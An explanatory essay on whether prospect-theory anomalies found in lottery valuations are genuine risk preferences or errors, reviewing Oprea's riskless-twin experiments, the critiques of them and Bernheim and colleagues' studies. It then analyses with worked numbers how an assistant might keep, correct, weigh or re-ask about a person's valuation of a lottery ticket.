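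Variations of the experiment and an earlier run added 489 people, for a total of 673. Describing the options with four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea concludes that the arithmetic is not the main obstacle, and suggests that many people make a casual guess rather than the effort to set the problem up. Having subjects state a price directly instead of filling in a price list changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. University students with five times the incentive showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both tasks. For these students, the pattern was 82% as strong in the riskless twins as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

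Oprea infers that the anomalies are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value. On this view, theories that treat the anomalies as tastes are "unlikely to contain much normative content", and neither welfare analysis nor policy should accommodate them. A learner that accepted this would treat most of the $3.50 gap in the $19 valuation as error.

Oprea claims that valuations are a poor way to identify people's tastes for risk, not that people have no such tastes. A gap between how people value a lottery and its riskless twin doesn't have to come from taste either, because risk can itself make a problem harder. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, whom Oprea cites, studied a bidding task in which people tend to offer too much. This mistake was 20 percentage points less common when the experimenters replaced the uncertain value with its average.

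### Did the subjects understand the twins?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analyzed the data and blamed the results on confusion. Before each set of tasks, subjects had stated the chance of receiving $16, $8, $4 and $0 from a set of 100 boxes, 50 with $16 and 50 with nothing. They could answer 0%, 50% or 100%. For the twin, the correct answers are 100% for $8 and 0% for the other amounts. Someone who mistakes the twin for a lottery will answer 50% for $16 and for $0, and 0% for $8.

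Data Colada reports that 75% of subjects got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued each twin at exactly the amount it paid and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. If these are the subjects who understood the task, the anomalies do disappear when the risk is removed.

The critics also looked for incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25. About 3% of people gave such answers in earlier experiments, compared with 21% in Oprea's. Even among his subjects who made no errors on the questions, the rate was 12.4%, higher than in the whole sample of any earlier study in the comparison.

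The difference matters because random answers can imitate the fourfold pattern, as described in the first section. Someone who answers at random will value the 10% ticket above the 90% ticket about half the time. If only people answering at random do this, and each person has one chance to do it, a rate of 21% means that about 42% of people answered at random, and a rate of 3% means that about 6% did. If random answers average $12.50, the average valuation of a 90% chance of $25 would be too low by $4.20 in the first case and by 60 cents in the second.

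So random answers could explain much of what Oprea found, but probably not the anomalies in earlier experiments. A steady pull towards the middle could still explain the earlier anomalies, because someone who values the 90% ticket at $19 and the 10% ticket at $6 is coherent.

#### Means, medians and training

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the choice of statistic makes the anomalies seem to vanish. Among subjects who made no errors, the mean valuation of twins still departs from the right answer in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the departure is highly significant in every fourfold and loss aversion task.

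Both sides can be right. Suppose 60% of people value the twin of the 90% ticket correctly at $22.50, and the other 40% answer at random, with an average of $12.50. The median is $22.50 because most people answer correctly, but the mean is $18.50 because the random answers are too low on average.

Oprea gives more weight to the direction of the deviations. About 75% of them go the way prospect theory predicts, both in the lotteries and in their riskless twins. But random answers between $0 and $25 would deviate in that direction at least as often. They would be too low for a 90% chance of $25 about nine times in ten, and too low for a 75% chance about three times in four. So we can't tell from the direction whether people used a systematic shortcut or weren't paying attention.

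Oprea also doesn't accept that the 75% who made an error were confused when the experiment began. The questions were meant to teach, and subjects had no incentive to be right the first time. They got feedback on each wrong answer and had to correct it before going on. The share who got a question about the twin wrong fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% of subjects answered all the relevant questions about twins as if the twins were lotteries. Oprea therefore reads the total number of errors mainly as a measure of how little effort a subject made.

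The valuations of lotteries offer some support for this reading. Subjects who made more errors on the questions showed stronger anomalies in both lotteries and twins. Low effort can explain this because it moves both valuations towards the middle of the scale, whereas mistaking a twin for a lottery should have no effect on how subjects value lotteries.

#### What the correlation can show

In the reply, Oprea bases the case about lotteries mainly on a correlation across people. People who misjudge the twins also tend to show anomalies in lotteries, so they probably use similar shortcuts in both. The correlation is about as strong among subjects who made no errors on the questions.

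*Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) reports that the critics think noise produces the correlation too. This could happen in a made-up population where three quarters of people are careful and the rest answer at random. The careful people value twins correctly on average, but a real taste shifts their valuations of lotteries by $2 in the direction of the fourfold pattern. Random answering shifts the other group's valuations of both twins and lotteries by about $8. If individual averages also vary within each group with a standard deviation of $2, independently for twins and lotteries, the correlation across the population is 0.69. That is higher than the correlation Oprea found, although most people in this population make no systematic mistakes.

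The same correlation appears among subjects who made no errors on the questions. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some of those subjects still gave incoherent valuations. The correlation is good evidence that some people do badly at both tasks, but weaker evidence that the typical person's attitude to risk is a mistake.

Banki and his co-authors subtracted each person's error on the twin from their valuation of the lottery, much like the correction described earlier. A pattern like prospect theory's remained for subjects who had made no errors on the questions, but not for the others. Oprea points out that the remaining pattern is small compared with the original anomalies, even for the most sophisticated subjects.

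Like the earlier correction, the subtraction goes wrong if people misunderstand the twin. If someone whose true value for the 90% ticket is $19 mistakes its twin for the lottery half the time, they will value the twin at $20.75 on average. The learner will then treat $1.75 of their dislike of risk as error.

Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, suggests that the disagreement is partly about words, since the twins were meant to detect what the critics call measurement error, including fairly random answers. For a learner, though, the type of error matters. A person who misjudges a 10% chance of $25 as worth $6 will usually choose it over a sure $4. Someone who gave the $6 answer at random will choose it about half the time if they are still not paying attention, and rarely if they are paying attention.

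### Wakker's objection

One can accept all of Oprea's findings and still reject his conclusion. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that finding the anomalies in tasks without risk confirms prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as how people sense changes in temperature or brightness, and cited evidence from riskless tasks. They also never said that the pattern was rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

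Wakker argues that it is a logical error to infer from a shared mechanism that there is no risk preference. People share most of their genes with apes and are still people. Likewise, a preference about risk can share its causes with other preferences and still be a preference about risk.

Much of this dispute comes from the two economists using "preference" differently. Wakker means whatever people's choices reveal, including mistakes, while Oprea means the ordering that counts for their welfare. Oprea sees the experiment as evidence that prospect theory describes shortcuts, not tastes. Wakker also wants the fourfold pattern removed before anyone uses choices to judge welfare, and cites his earlier work with Bleichrodt and Pinto on how to do it. A learner that followed either economist would discount the pattern.

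But the objection also helps defend the view that the anomalies are legitimate tastes. A person who is uneasy in the dark may be uneasy even in their own hallway, where nothing can happen to them. The unease is misplaced there, but this doesn't show that it is misplaced on an unlit street. Likewise, an aversion to empty boxes could be a mistake in the twin, where they only lower an average, but reasonable in the lottery, where the person might end up with one. The learner can treat the aversion as a mistake in both only with a further assumption about which attitudes to risk are reasonable.

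### Choices instead of valuations

Random answers can't produce the fourfold pattern when people choose between a lottery and a sure amount, because they pull every choice towards 50:50. Wu ran such an experiment with lotteries and twins. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they chose lotteries, but showed no such difference with twins. This is evidence of a real attitude to risk, although only about half of people took the lottery with a 10% chance, where prospect theory predicts a clear majority.

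Other evidence suggests that the anomalies do survive. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which subjects chose between twins almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, and adds that few of them were incoherent. Wakker also expects a well-designed experiment to find the anomalies in twins, even though Wu's did not.

Bernheim and colleagues published the largest set of experiments on this question in March 2026. They studied two anomalies, the common ratio effect and risk aversion over small amounts. The second is an anomaly because an expected utility maximizer who turned down good bets over a few dollars would usually have to be absurdly cautious about large sums.

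In a typical task, subjects chose between two bags of colored tickets. Every ticket in one bag paid $28. In the other, 90% of the tickets paid $30 and the rest paid nothing, and the computer would draw one at random. In the riskless version of this task, every ticket in the second bag paid the same amount, written as a formula that came to 0.9 × $30 = $27. To test for the common ratio effect, the experimenters cut the chances of winning to a fifth of their original values, and in the riskless versions they cut both payments to a fifth.

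The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's expected value in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half. A person who maximizes expected value will therefore pick the safe option 50% of the time, as will one who chooses at random. Any excess over 50% has to come from a taste for safety or from an error that favors the safe option.

Some of the 999 subjects in the main experiment made all their choices first, and their results look much like Oprea's. Before the cut, they chose the safe option in 76% of lottery tasks and the matching option in 64% of twins. The common ratio effect was 17 percentage points in the lotteries and 14 in the twins.

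Other subjects had to fill in a table before each choice, showing how likely each color was and what it paid. A further experiment had no such tables but displayed a reminder in a red box that the twin did not involve any risk. Both changes had little effect on the lotteries and greatly weakened the pattern in the twins:

| Version | Safe option: lotteries | Safe option: twins | Common ratio effect: lotteries | Common ratio effect: twins | Wrong choices in twins |
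|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices first | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points | 24% |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points | 11% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points | 20% |
| Same pictures for lotteries and twins | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points | 31% |
| Same pictures and a reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points | 27% |

The tables also showed when a subject had mistaken a twin for a lottery, because the subject then wrote that tickets from the same bag paid different amounts. This happened in 12% of the twins. In those cases, subjects picked the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other 88%.

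Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the similarity arises mainly because people confused the tasks. The evidence for this is strong, but confusion doesn't explain all of the similarity. With tables, the "safe" option's share was five points above 50%. The confused 12% contributed about half of that excess, and people who had recognized that there was no risk contributed the rest.

#### Was the comparison too easy?

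A formula such as 0.9 × $30 sets the problem up for the subject. If setting it up is the hard part, as Oprea suspects, these twins leave out the very difficulty that causes the mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran another experiment with 1,200 people, whose results are in the last two rows of the table. Lotteries and twins used the same pictures of tickets with dollar amounts on them. The computer would pay one random ticket in the lottery and the average of all the tickets in the twin. (They counted only the first set of tasks that each person did, because the order affected the choices. Oprea had found no such effect.)

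Subjects made more mistakes in these twins than in the ones with formulas, but the mistakes were less one-sided. With a reminder, 27% of choices were wrong and the anomalies almost disappeared. So people find twins hard even when they know there is no risk, but this difficulty does not seem to make them prefer the safer-looking option.

Mistakes that go equally in both directions cancel out in these choices, but they could still distort valuations, because a price list leaves more room to err on one side than on the other. The experiments didn't include losses, so they don't test the full fourfold pattern or loss aversion. They give a learner good reason to take the safe choices seriously, but much less reason to trust a stated value of $19.

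The difference between choices and price lists also affects the argument about effort. Bernheim and colleagues reason that if errors on the comprehension questions only identified careless people who use the same shortcuts everywhere, subjects who made no errors should show weaker anomalies in lotteries. In the experiment with identical pictures, the anomalies were slightly stronger among these subjects. They took the safe option in 81% of the lottery tasks and 49% of the twins, while everyone else took it in 75% of the lottery tasks.

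This counts against a shared shortcut that favors the safe option, but not against plain inattention. Inattention would push choices towards 50:50 and so weaken the anomalies, but on a price list it strengthens them. That may be why Oprea found the opposite relationship in valuations.

Bernheim and colleagues have more direct evidence against the claim that training eliminated the confusion. In their main experiment, subjects who got practice questions about the twins wrong also received feedback, but they were still much more likely to mistake twins for lotteries later.

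### When matching patterns imply a mistake

A pattern that appears in both tasks may have a cause that makes the lottery choices mistakes, or one that leaves them open to either reading. Bernheim and colleagues list six possible causes and judge each against their data:

| Why twins and lotteries might look alike | Would this make the lottery choices mistakes? | Support in the data |
|---|---|---|
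| People mistake the twin for a lottery | No | Yes |
| People misread both tasks in the same way | Yes | No |
| People take the same shortcut in both tasks | Yes | No |
| People treat the twin like a lottery to avoid calculating | No | Possible |
| People make the same calculation errors in both tasks | Yes | No |
| People distrust their calculations in the twin and avoid options that need one | No | Possible |

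Subjects filled in 89% of the tables for lotteries correctly, and the anomalies were stronger in those tasks than in the rest. They took the safe option 75% of the time after a correct table and 67% of the time after an incorrect one. This is evidence against a shared misreading, such as ignoring the number of tickets and acting as if each color counted equally.

If people calculated in both tasks and made the same errors, their wrong answers should produce the anomalies. Bernheim and colleagues took the tables in which subjects had recognized the twin but miscalculated, and simulated someone who always picks the option with the higher calculated value. This person would choose the "safe" option 52% of the time and show a common ratio effect of one point, so the calculation errors had almost no systematic bias. The same subjects' actual choices were slightly more biased, so something other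 than arithmetic affected them.

The case against a shared shortcut relies more on what people said about their own thinking. In the experiment with the red reminder, 82% of subjects said they had calculated in the twins, compared with 48% in the lotteries. In the experiment with identical pictures, the anomalies in lotteries were about equally strong whether or not people reported using a shortcut. People may not notice their own shortcuts, but their reports fit the finding that most of the pattern in twins disappears when people understand the twins.

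The "No" for the last explanation in the table is too definite. Bernheim and colleagues tested this explanation with 375 people by varying which of two guaranteed payments was written as a formula. When the second payment was larger, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first was a formula, and 84% of the time if only the second was. When the first payment was larger, it made almost no difference which one was a formula. Some people apparently avoid an option because they aren't sure they have calculated its value correctly.

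The same distrust could make a lottery look worse. About half of the subjects said they calculated when choosing lotteries, and a sure $28 needs no calculation. Some of their apparent dislike of risk could then be a dislike of relying on their own arithmetic, which a learner could relieve by doing the arithmetic for them. The "No" in the table means that this explanation doesn't show the lottery choices to be mistakes, not that the choices are correct.

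### Understanding and confidence as signs of error

Besides comparing lotteries with their twins, we can look for mistakes by using the tables to check whether people understood what they were choosing. By this test the anomalies look like tastes, since they were stronger when the tables were correct. The common ratio effect was 15 points after a correct table and 8 after an incorrect one.

But people can understand their options and still choose badly. Bernheim and colleagues measured how often the test misses such mistakes by applying it to twins, which have a right answer. When subjects filled in the table before choosing, they chose the smaller payment in 11% of the twins, and in about a quarter of those cases the table had no errors. The test probably misses more mistakes in lotteries, where a person who knows all the prizes and probabilities must still work out how much they mind the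 risk.

For lotteries there is only an indirect measure of this. Some subjects turned down $28 for a 90% chance of $30 in one task and preferred $26 to the same lottery in another. No single value for the lottery fits both choices. Reversals like this occurred in 6% of the 1,614 cases where someone had faced both versions of a task, and errors in the tables flagged only a quarter of them. (A person who is close to indifferent could also reverse their choice without having made a mistake that matters.)

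Confidence ratings point to the opposite conclusion from the twins. Bernheim and colleagues asked subjects to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When the rating for a lottery task was below 50, people chose the safe option 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise, and the common ratio effect reversed. If low confidence were a sign of error, these results would imply that people err when they don't show the anomalies.

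A further experiment with 600 people explains why. Subjects rated eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence. The top-rated reason implied a possible mistake, such as not understanding the options, in only 22% of cases for lotteries, compared with 52% for twins. In half of the lottery cases, the top reason was the riskiness of the chosen option. Someone who takes a 90% chance of $30 may be certain that it was the right choice and still be unsure that it will pay.

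The wording of the question may have contributed to this. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, which discusses this part of the study, includes a question that asks people to distinguish certainty about having made their best decision from certainty about receiving the money. Bernheim and colleagues had repeated their experiment with a more precise question about confidence and a check that people understood it. Reasons that implied a possible mistake then came top for 38% of the lottery choices, which is an improvement, but reasons that didn't imply one came top for 81%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because subjects could rate several reasons equally highly.)

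These experiments also complicate the idea that uncertain people respond too weakly to a lottery's probabilities. Low confidence went with weaker responses to changes in the riskless twins but stronger responses to changes in the lotteries. A learner that used low confidence to estimate how far a choice had drifted towards a default could therefore correct a lottery choice in the wrong direction.

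## What a learner should do with a disputed anomaly

An assistant has to choose between $20 for sure and a 90% chance of $25 for the person who valued that ticket at $19. If the $19 reflects a preference, the ticket is worth a dollar less to them than the offer. If the earlier correction based on a risk-free twin is right, the ticket is worth $20.63 and selling it loses them 63 cents. The experiments don't settle which is true of this person, and the assistant has to decide anyway. It could follow any of five policies:

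| Policy | What the assistant does about the $20 offer |
|---|---|
| Keep the anomaly as a preference | Accepts it |
| Correct the anomaly | Refuses it |
| Drop the $19 from the evidence | Looks for other signs of what the ticket is worth |
| Carry both readings and weigh them | Refuses it if the corrected reading is likely enough |
| Ask the person again in a simpler form | Acts on the new answer |

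### Which choices count as evidence

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a general method in 2009, which *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) describes in two steps. The analyst first identifies the choices that deserve deference, called the welfare-relevant domain, and then ranks the options using only those choices. One option counts as better than another if, within the domain, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

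The choices in the domain don't have to agree with each other. In one of Bernheim and Taubinsky's examples, Norman has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies between $50 and $60 depending on how someone asks. If nothing disqualifies any of his answers, the tickets are worth $50 to $60 to him, and the analyst reports the range. Similarly, an assistant that accepts both $19 and $20.63 should refuse any offer below $19 and accept any offer above $20.63. The method gives no ranking for an offer of $20. (The person never actually said $20.63, but the method allows analysts to estimate missing choices with a model.)

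To exclude a choice as a mistake, a learner needs a definition of a mistake that isn't circular. If mistakes are choices that conflict with true preferences, and we learn true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes, we can't identify either. Bernheim and Taubinsky instead identify a mistake when the person would choose differently under another presentation or menu, and misunderstood their options in one of the two cases but not in the other. A different choice alone is not enough. For example, several studies have found that the weather affects decisions about the future, but nobody has shown that rain distorts people's judgment and sunshine doesn't.

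Reading a 90% chance as 70% would therefore disqualify the $19, but hating the ten empty boxes would not. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, defends revised premises for this kind of analysis. Psychology has plenty of evidence that people misjudge which outcomes an option leads to. But if someone understands the outcomes and prefers one that the analyst wouldn't, the analyst merely disagrees with them.

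A choice that fails a test for misunderstanding is excluded from the domain. Bernheim and colleagues point out that passing means only that the choice lacks the particular flaw the test detects, not that it is sound. Suppose Norman likes oranges better than bananas and bananas better than apples, but always mistakes apples for oranges. He will take an apple over a banana every time. Because his choices are consistent, a test for contradictions would not detect his mistake.

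Bernheim and colleagues worry more about false alarms than about missed errors. Analysts can combine several tests, so a second test may catch an error the first one missed, but it won't restore a sound choice the first one threw out. False alarms are especially serious when they lead to overruling someone, which in their view requires a high standard of proof.

Their own data show that overruling a choice is much riskier than ignoring it. People who had just filled in the table for a risk-free twin incorrectly still picked the larger payment 65% of the time. An assistant that ignored all of these choices would lose some evidence, but one that reversed them would make the person worse off about two-thirds of the time.

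Oprea takes the opposing view, that patterns caused by complexity should carry no weight in judging welfare. On this view, the assistant doesn't need to show that this person misunderstood this ticket, because the results with risk-free twins are enough to classify the pattern as an error. Oprea also cites studies in which people endorsed the rules of expected utility theory but broke them in their choices, and others in which anomalies faded with experience. If the $19 is an error of this kind, deferring to it doesn't help the person.

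The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Oprea's standard rejects a whole pattern at once, so it depends heavily on the twins being a fair comparison. That is more doubtful for choices than for stated values such as the $19. But even someone who fully accepts Oprea's view learns only which evidence to ignore. Replacing the $19 with the expected value of $22.50 would also require assuming that this person doesn't mind risk.

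### Keeping, correcting or dropping the anomaly

Keeping the anomaly is the best policy when the person understood the ticket and the assistant's only evidence of error is that the answer is odd. Unlike the assistant, the person knows how it would feel to end up with nothing. This policy also needs no theory of how people err. It typically fails by repeating the person's mistake. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. An assistant that treated this as a preference would pay $13 for every such ticket and lose an average of $8 on each.

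Even a real preference may not carry over when someone else makes the choice. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norma, who always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she couldn't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. She secretly wishes someone else would decide and give her all of it. None of her choices can reveal this, because she is responsible for every choice she makes.

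The same could be true of the person who takes a sure $3,000 because they would hate to refuse it and then lose. If an assistant refuses it for them, they may feel no regret or they may be furious with the assistant, and their past choices don't show which.

Correcting the anomaly works best when the learner knows how the error arises. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a model of people who bet on a fair coin and believe that heads becomes more likely after a run of tails. With enough bets, a learner can estimate both their mistaken odds and their attitude to risk, then replace the mistaken odds with the true ones. Wakker would use prospect theory to correct choices between lotteries in the same way.

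A learner could wrongly remove a taste because it has labeled part of its model as a bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of a person who plans to have salad for lunch but orders pizza at lunchtime. Economists usually model this with a parameter that gives extra weight to the present. Many call that parameter a bias and conclude that salad is better for the person. But one could also argue that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan ahead. The equation would be the same, but pizza would be better for the person. The correction to $20.63 has a firmer basis because the twin has a right answer, but it still assumes that the same pull affects the lottery.

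Dropping the $19 requires less knowledge than correcting it. The assistant needs evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't need to know how far the error moved the answer or in which direction. However, dropping the answer may leave the assistant with very little information. Without the $19, it knows only that the ticket is worth between $0 and $25. It could look at the choices of people who understand lotteries well, as some economists use doctors' choices to judge what informed patients would want. But experts' tastes may differ from other people's, and Bernheim and Taubinsky note that medical training might encourage hypochondria.

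Which choices a learner keeps as evidence of preferences also depends on the test it uses to screen out mistakes. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, the anomalies pass tests of understanding and confidence but fail the comparison with risk-free twins, taken at face value. Analysts should therefore choose the test before seeing the data, because otherwise they can get almost any answer.

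### Weighing the two readings

The assistant doesn't have to commit to one reading. Let *p* be the probability that the corrected reading is right. Keeping the ticket gains the person $0.63 with probability *p* and loses them $1 with probability 1 − *p*, compared with taking the $20. The ticket is better if

0.63 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 1/1.63, or about 0.61. At even odds the assistant should take the $20, because wrongly keeping the ticket costs more than wrongly selling it.

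The threshold depends on the offer. The table's last column shows how much the person would gain on average, at even odds, if the assistant could learn which reading is right before deciding.

| Offer | Keep the ticket if *p* is above | Value of finding out at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| $18.50 | Keep it on either reading | Nothing |
| $19.50 | 0.31 | 25 cents |
| $20.00 | 0.61 | 31 cents |
| $20.50 | 0.92 | 6 cents |
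| $21.00 | Sell it on either reading | Nothing |

For the $20 offer, an assistant that doesn't find out takes the $20. One that does find out takes the $20 half the time and keeps a ticket worth $20.63 the other half. The average gain from finding out is half of 63 cents, or about 31 cents, so a question that costs more than this isn't worth asking. If the person's time is worth the $13.11 an hour that Oprea's online subjects earned, the question has to take less than about a minute and a half.

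This assumes that the answer always identifies the right reading. If it does so only 80% of the time, asking is worth about 15 cents. If it does so only 60% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because even an answer that favored the corrected reading would raise that reading's probability only from 0.5 to 0.6. That is still below the threshold, so the assistant would take the $20 whatever the person said.

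The calculation can also include the harm of wrongly overruling someone. The person's valuation implies they would sell, so keeping the ticket goes against their stated wishes. If overruling someone who meant what they said does an extra dollar's worth of harm through annoyance and lost trust, the threshold rises from 0.61 to 2/2.63, or 0.76.

Weighing the two readings is the natural policy when both are plausible and the assistant can't ask, but it requires an estimate of *p*, the probability that the choice is a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective method for estimating this probability, and doubt that any method could avoid arbitrary assumptions. For example, an analyst might assume that choices cluster around what people really want and treat outliers as probable mistakes. But if most ways of presenting a choice cause mistakes, the outliers are the best guide to what people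 want. Behavior alone can't supply the normative assumptions, so *p* partly reflects the assistant's own view of what counts as an error.

The assistant only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. Someone who puts it between 0.2 and 0.6 should take the $20, and needn't argue about the exact figure. The calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable on both readings. This is reasonable for one person and a small ticket, but would be harder to defend if one reading involved intense fear of a loss.

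### Asking again in a simpler form

By asking again, the assistant can use an actual choice instead of a model of the person's errors. It could show the ticket as nine full boxes and one empty one, print the average payout underneath, and ask whether the person wants to keep the ticket or take $20. The analyst can then compare the old and new choices directly, with few assumptions about how people think, which Bernheim and Taubinsky consider an important advantage.

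The policy works only if the new question removes the difficulty. Oprea expects that printing the average would remove most errors in the risk-free twins but not in the lotteries. The average is the answer in a twin, but someone valuing a lottery still has to work out how much they mind the risk. Oprea cites several studies in which showing people the average did little to change how they valued lotteries. If the person still says $19, they may dislike the risk, or they may still be guessing.

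A new answer can also mislead. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a person who dislikes risk might act as if they didn't when the stakes are small, because calculating the average is easier than working out how they feel about the risk. Printing the average on the ticket removes even that calculation, so an answer of $22.50 could be a shortcut that conceals a real dislike of risk.

#### Creating a preference

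There may also be no preference to find. Some psychologists argue that people often have no settled view of what an option is worth until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, people formed both the $19 answer and the answer to the simpler question when asked, and the second isn't more genuine just because its question was clearer. This also undermines the weighing policy, which assumes that one of the two readings is true.

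Bernheim and Taubinsky criticize a common procedure in which researchers point out that someone's choices are inconsistent and ask them to think again. The person may change an answer because they feel they are supposed to. The researcher then records a clear preference even though the person was torn. An assistant could easily make the same mistake by saying that the ticket pays $22.50 on average and asking whether the person still wants to sell it for $20.

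One safeguard is to ask two simple questions on different days, one framed to raise the person's valuation and the other to lower it. The first could emphasize the average of $22.50, and the second the one box in ten that is empty. If the person values the ticket at about $20.60 both times, they probably have a settled preference, and the correction was about right. If they say $22 the first time and $18 the second, the simpler questions have not settled on one value. The assistant should then treat the ticket as worth $18 to $22 and be slow to overrule whatever the person says about the offer.

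The assistant might instead ask whether the person wants it to correct their valuations. Asking respects their authority over the decision, but they could misjudge that question too. In another of Bernheim and Taubinsky's examples, Norma can take a 100-question test in history or biology, and earns $1 for each correct answer. She would get 80% right in history and 85% in biology, so switching to biology is worth $5 to her. But she believes the figures are 70% and 95%, so she would pay up to $25 to switch. Likewise, people who overrate their own arithmetic will turn down help they need.

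### Why the corrected premium is still too large

Even after the errors are removed, the valuation violates expected utility theory, at least in the usual version, where utility depends on a person's total wealth. Under that version, a premium of $1.87 is far too large for such a small ticket.

Suppose a person always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich they are. Rabin (2000) showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this person must also turn down any even bet that could lose them $100, even if they could win an unlimited amount. Refusing the small bet means that the next $11 adds no more to their utility than the last $10 did, so a dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. They would also refuse the bet if they were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh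 over the next $21, and so on. By the time they are $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was, so even large prizes add almost nothing to their utility.

The same reasoning applies to the ticket. Suppose the person would give up $1.87 to avoid its risk at any level of wealth. The utility function with this property is

*u*(*x*) = −exp(−*a* × *x*),

where *x* is wealth and *a* measures the dislike of risk. A premium of $1.87 requires *a* to be about 0.049 per dollar. A coin toss that could lose *L* dollars is then unacceptable at any prize if exp(*a* × *L*) is above 2, which happens when *L* is above about $14. This person would refuse to risk $15 on a coin toss for a chance of winning a billion dollars.

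A more precise correction is unlikely to help. Even the lowest premium in the earlier example with one-dollar price steps, $0.67, implies refusing any coin toss that could lose $34. Someone with $20,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would pay only about a seventh of a cent to avoid the ticket's risk.

A learner that expects people to follow expected utility theory might conclude that it hasn't corrected enough for error. It could assume a pull towards $12.50 strong enough to make the premium vanish. The theory would then hold, but only because the learner chose the size of the error to get that result, so this is no evidence that the person doesn't mind risk.

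The premium could also be a real preference that depends on the ticket rather than on total wealth. Someone who judges each ticket as a gain or loss relative to their current wealth can dislike small risks without refusing every large bet. Economists disagree about whether such a person still counts as an expected utility maximizer. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility theory, so giving up the theory does not automatically solve the problem.

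The assistant can still use $20.63 to decide about this ticket and others of a similar size. It shouldn't fit a utility function to that figure and use the function to manage the person's pension, because the function would imply that the person is absurdly cautious.

### Stakes, reversibility and the number of people

Asking is more worthwhile when the stakes are larger. If the choice is between $20,000 and a 90% chance of $25,000, and both readings scale up with the prize, the threshold is still 0.61. But finding out which reading is right is worth about $310, enough to pay for a long conversation or an hour with an adviser. For a single $25 ticket, it is usually better to follow the person's own answer than to bother them with questions.

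However, the readings may not hold for larger stakes. The person with $20,000 and logarithmic utility would give up about $1,000 to avoid the risk in the large ticket without making any error. A learner that has seen them make mistakes with small tickets should therefore not assume that their caution about large ones is a mistake. It needs evidence from choices with similarly large stakes.

Reversibility mainly affects how willing the assistant should be to act on a correction. If the $20 offer stays open for a week, the assistant can keep the ticket for now and ask when it is convenient. If the person can undo the assistant's decision for 20 cents, wrongly keeping the ticket costs them 20 cents instead of $1, and the threshold falls from 0.61 to 0.24. But this works only if the person notices and objects. Someone who isn't sure what the ticket is worth may accept whatever the assistant did,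 and the assistant shouldn't take their silence as agreement. When the decision is final, the assistant has more reason to keep to the person's stated valuation.

Bernheim and colleagues note that someone who decides for many people at once can spread the effort of thinking across all of them. A shortcut can therefore be sensible for each person and still lead to choices that an assistant serving many people could improve.

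Research is also worth more when more people are affected, but its value depends on whether they are alike. Suppose a million people each hold the $25 ticket and value it at $19. If the same reading is right for all of them, and each reading is equally likely, a study that settled which one is right would be worth about $310,000. Without the study, an assistant that kept all the tickets would have an even chance of costing them $1 million in total, and their losses would not average out.

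If instead half of the people dislike risk and half are making an error, no single rule suits everyone. Compared with making the best decision for each person, selling every ticket costs an average of 31 cents per person and keeping every ticket costs 50 cents. A study that only confirmed the even split would not change what the assistant does. The assistant would do better to ask each person, if asking costs less than 31 cents per person, or to sell by default and let people keep their tickets if they want to.
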